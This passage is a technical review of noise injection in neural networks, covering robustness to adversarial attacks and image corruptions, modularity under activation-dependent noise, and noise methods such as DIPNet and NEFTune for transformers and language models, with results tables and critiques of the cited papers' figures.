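The effect of noise depends on its direction as well as its variance. For noise with covariance C at layer k, the penalty under squared error becomes ½Tr(J_k C J_kᵀ), averaged over the data. If noise with a total variance of 0.02 is added to the hidden layer of the tiny network, and the two units receive independent noise of equal variance, the penalty is 0.03. If all the noise lies along one direction instead, the penalty ranges from about 0.008 to 0.052, depending on that direction.

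The table gives the accuracy of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, averaged over ten runs. The noise was in the second layer and stayed on after training. Its variance per unit was 2.0 for the attacks and 0.5 for the other changes.

| Change to the test images | Full | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD attack, limit 0.16 | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square attack, limit 0.16 | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
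| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Black square over part of the image | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 70% | 62% | 59% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

AutoPGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. (The paper's text gives 55%, 34% and 24% for AutoPGD at almost the same limit, but those figures fit its results for a weaker attack, at 0.10.)

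The results for blur, rotation and the black square are the most convincing. These changes don't use the network's gradients, so the noise can't help by misleading an attacker. Correlated noise more than doubled accuracy on blurred and rotated images, while independent noise of equal variance made almost no difference in these tests. But each noise shape was derived from the same kind of change it was tested on, and gave little or no protection against most other kinds. Someone with blurred images for shaping the noise could also train the network on them directly, and the paper does not compare the two approaches.

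Noise shapes derived from attacks transferred much better to other attacks. Even the covariance produced by adding Gaussian noise to the images worked well. Against AutoPGD at a limit of 0.18, it gave 33% accuracy, compared with 25% for the covariance derived from AutoPGD. At a limit of 0.04, it did slightly worse than the AutoPGD covariance, with 69% compared with 72%.

This experiment is relevant to the choice between input noise and all-layer noise because input noise is correlated by the time it reaches a hidden layer, while all-layer noise adds independent noise there. Correlated noise protected better against strong attacks, but the experiment did not test input noise directly because the scaling factor changed the noise's strength.

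The best layer was always one of the three convolutional layers, never one of the fully connected layers after them. The first two compare as follows under AutoPGD at a limit of 0.10:

| Noisy layer | Full | Diagonal | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 56% | 50% |
| Second | 54% | 37% | 26% |

Moving the identity noise from the second layer to the first helped almost as much as keeping it in the second and giving it the full covariance. This agrees with the result for worst-case perturbations, but the design also favours early layers because it freezes all the weights up to the noisy layer, which leaves fewer layers to adapt when the noise is added later in the network. The paper did not test noise in several hidden layers at once.

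### Noise that grows with the activation

The variance of the noise can also depend on the activation. Qian and colleagues made it proportional to |h|^α, where h is the unit's activation. Additive noise has α = 0 and multiplicative noise has α = 2. At α = 1 the noise resembles that of real neurons, whose firing often follows Poisson statistics, with a variance proportional to the mean. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the average squared error (here without the factor of ½) by

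σ² Σ_j |h_j|^α Σ_i w_ij²

where w_ij is the weight from hidden unit j to output i. With additive noise, only the weights matter. With the other two kinds, a unit's output weights cost more when the unit is more active.

They then trained networks with three hidden layers to compute four functions at once, each depending on a different input. Networks trained without noise or with additive noise of standard deviation 0.1 mixed the four inputs and separated them again later. Those trained with Poisson-like or multiplicative noise became modular, with a separate group of units for each function.

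Additive noise does not push a network to keep signals in separate hidden units. Suppose two hidden units carry x_1 and x_2, and two outputs copy them. If the units instead carried the mixtures (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and (x_1 − x_2)/√2, the outputs would need different weights, but the squares of those weights would still add up to 2, so the penalty would be the same.

With Poisson-like noise, the penalty in this example is proportional to |h_1| + |h_2|. When x = (1, 0), this sum is 1 for separate units and 1.41 for mixed ones. When x = (1, 1), it is 2 for separate units and 1.41 for mixed ones. Separate units therefore have a lower average penalty when the inputs are rarely active together. Likewise, Qian and colleagues found that even linear networks became modular under Poisson-like noise when only one input at a time was non-zero.

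With multiplicative noise, both arrangements had the same loss in a linear network, and no modules formed, but they did form with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by 0.1.

Stronger multiplicative noise made the networks more modular but raised their test loss. The networks also needed exponentially more training examples to form modules as the number of inputs grew. These results come from small regression problems with a modular structure built in, so they don't show that additive noise is a worse choice for image classifiers.

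### Transformers

Very few experiments have compared noise placements in transformers. The closest is *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Its method, DIPNet, adds Gaussian noise to the input of every layer during both training and inference, learns the noise's variance, and penalises the variation the noise causes in the output.

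They fine-tuned vision transformers of three sizes on CIFAR-100. The training images carried Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, and the test images were clean. The table shows test accuracy when DIPNet added its own noise to different numbers of layers:

| Layers with DIPNet noise | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 75.7% | 69.1% |
| First | 50.4% | 75.6% | 68.8% |
| First two | 51.9% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
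| All | 51.6% | 78.2% | 69.3% |

Noise on every layer beat noise on the first layer alone at all three sizes, but noise on the first two layers beat both at two of them. The table doesn't show variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. All the networks also had noise added to their training images.

How the noise strength changed during training also mattered. DIPNet's noise coefficient started small and grew to about 1.41. When Hao and colleagues held it at that final value throughout training, all three transformers did worse than with no DIPNet noise.

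They also compared DIPNet with noise on the inputs alone, this time training on clean images. Input noise cut the accuracy of the smallest transformer from 84.7% to 65.5%, while DIPNet raised it to 85.4%. But the stated standard deviation of the input noise was only 0.01, which seems far too small to cause such a drop, so this comparison is hard to trust.

For language models, they fine-tuned three networks of 3 to 4 billion parameters on school mathematics problems:

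| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 74.5% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Input noise | 75.6% | 33.1% | 41.2% |
| DIPNet | 75.7% | 35.6% | 42.1% |

DIPNet's lead over input noise on Qwen amounts to one of the 1,319 test problems. Only the gain on Llama is sizeable, and all the runs used the same random seed. The input-noise runs also lacked DIPNet's learned variances and output penalty, so the difference may not be due to where the noise was added.

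*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* includes a small test on a vision transformer, with noise added only after the first block. At the best noise strength for each attack limit, noise with full covariance again protected better against PGD than the other two shapes.

The best shape of input noise may also depend on the architecture. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) alternated clean training epochs with epochs in which they added noise to the inputs but not to the hidden layers. Convolutional networks gained more from impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, while vision transformers gained more from Gaussian noise. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that impulse noise discourages convolutional networks from relying on fine local detail, while Gaussian noise makes transformers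 less likely to pick up misleading large-scale patterns.

Their derivation shows one clear difference between the two. Gaussian noise leaves the average image unchanged, but impulse noise moves it towards grey. If each pixel x_i, on a scale from 0 to 1, has probability p of being replaced, the average loss changes to first order by

p Σ_i (½ − x_i) ∂loss/∂x_i

Wiemann and colleagues call this a Jacobian regulariser. But it can be negative, so, unlike the penalty from Gaussian noise, it doesn't always favour smaller slopes.

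*NEFTune* (2023) adds uniform rather than Gaussian noise during the fine-tuning of language models. The noise goes into the token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text at the model's input. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) cites a rise with this technique from 29.79% to 64.69% for LLaMA-2-7B on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

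Other studies add noise deeper in the network. *HyPe* (2022) adds Gaussian or uniform noise to the hidden states entering every layer. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) perturbs selected layers and reports fewer false statements. *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Kang and colleagues that adds Gaussian noise to the early layers. These studies used different models, tasks and kinds of noise, so we can't tell from their gains whether noise works better on the embeddings or in deeper layers.
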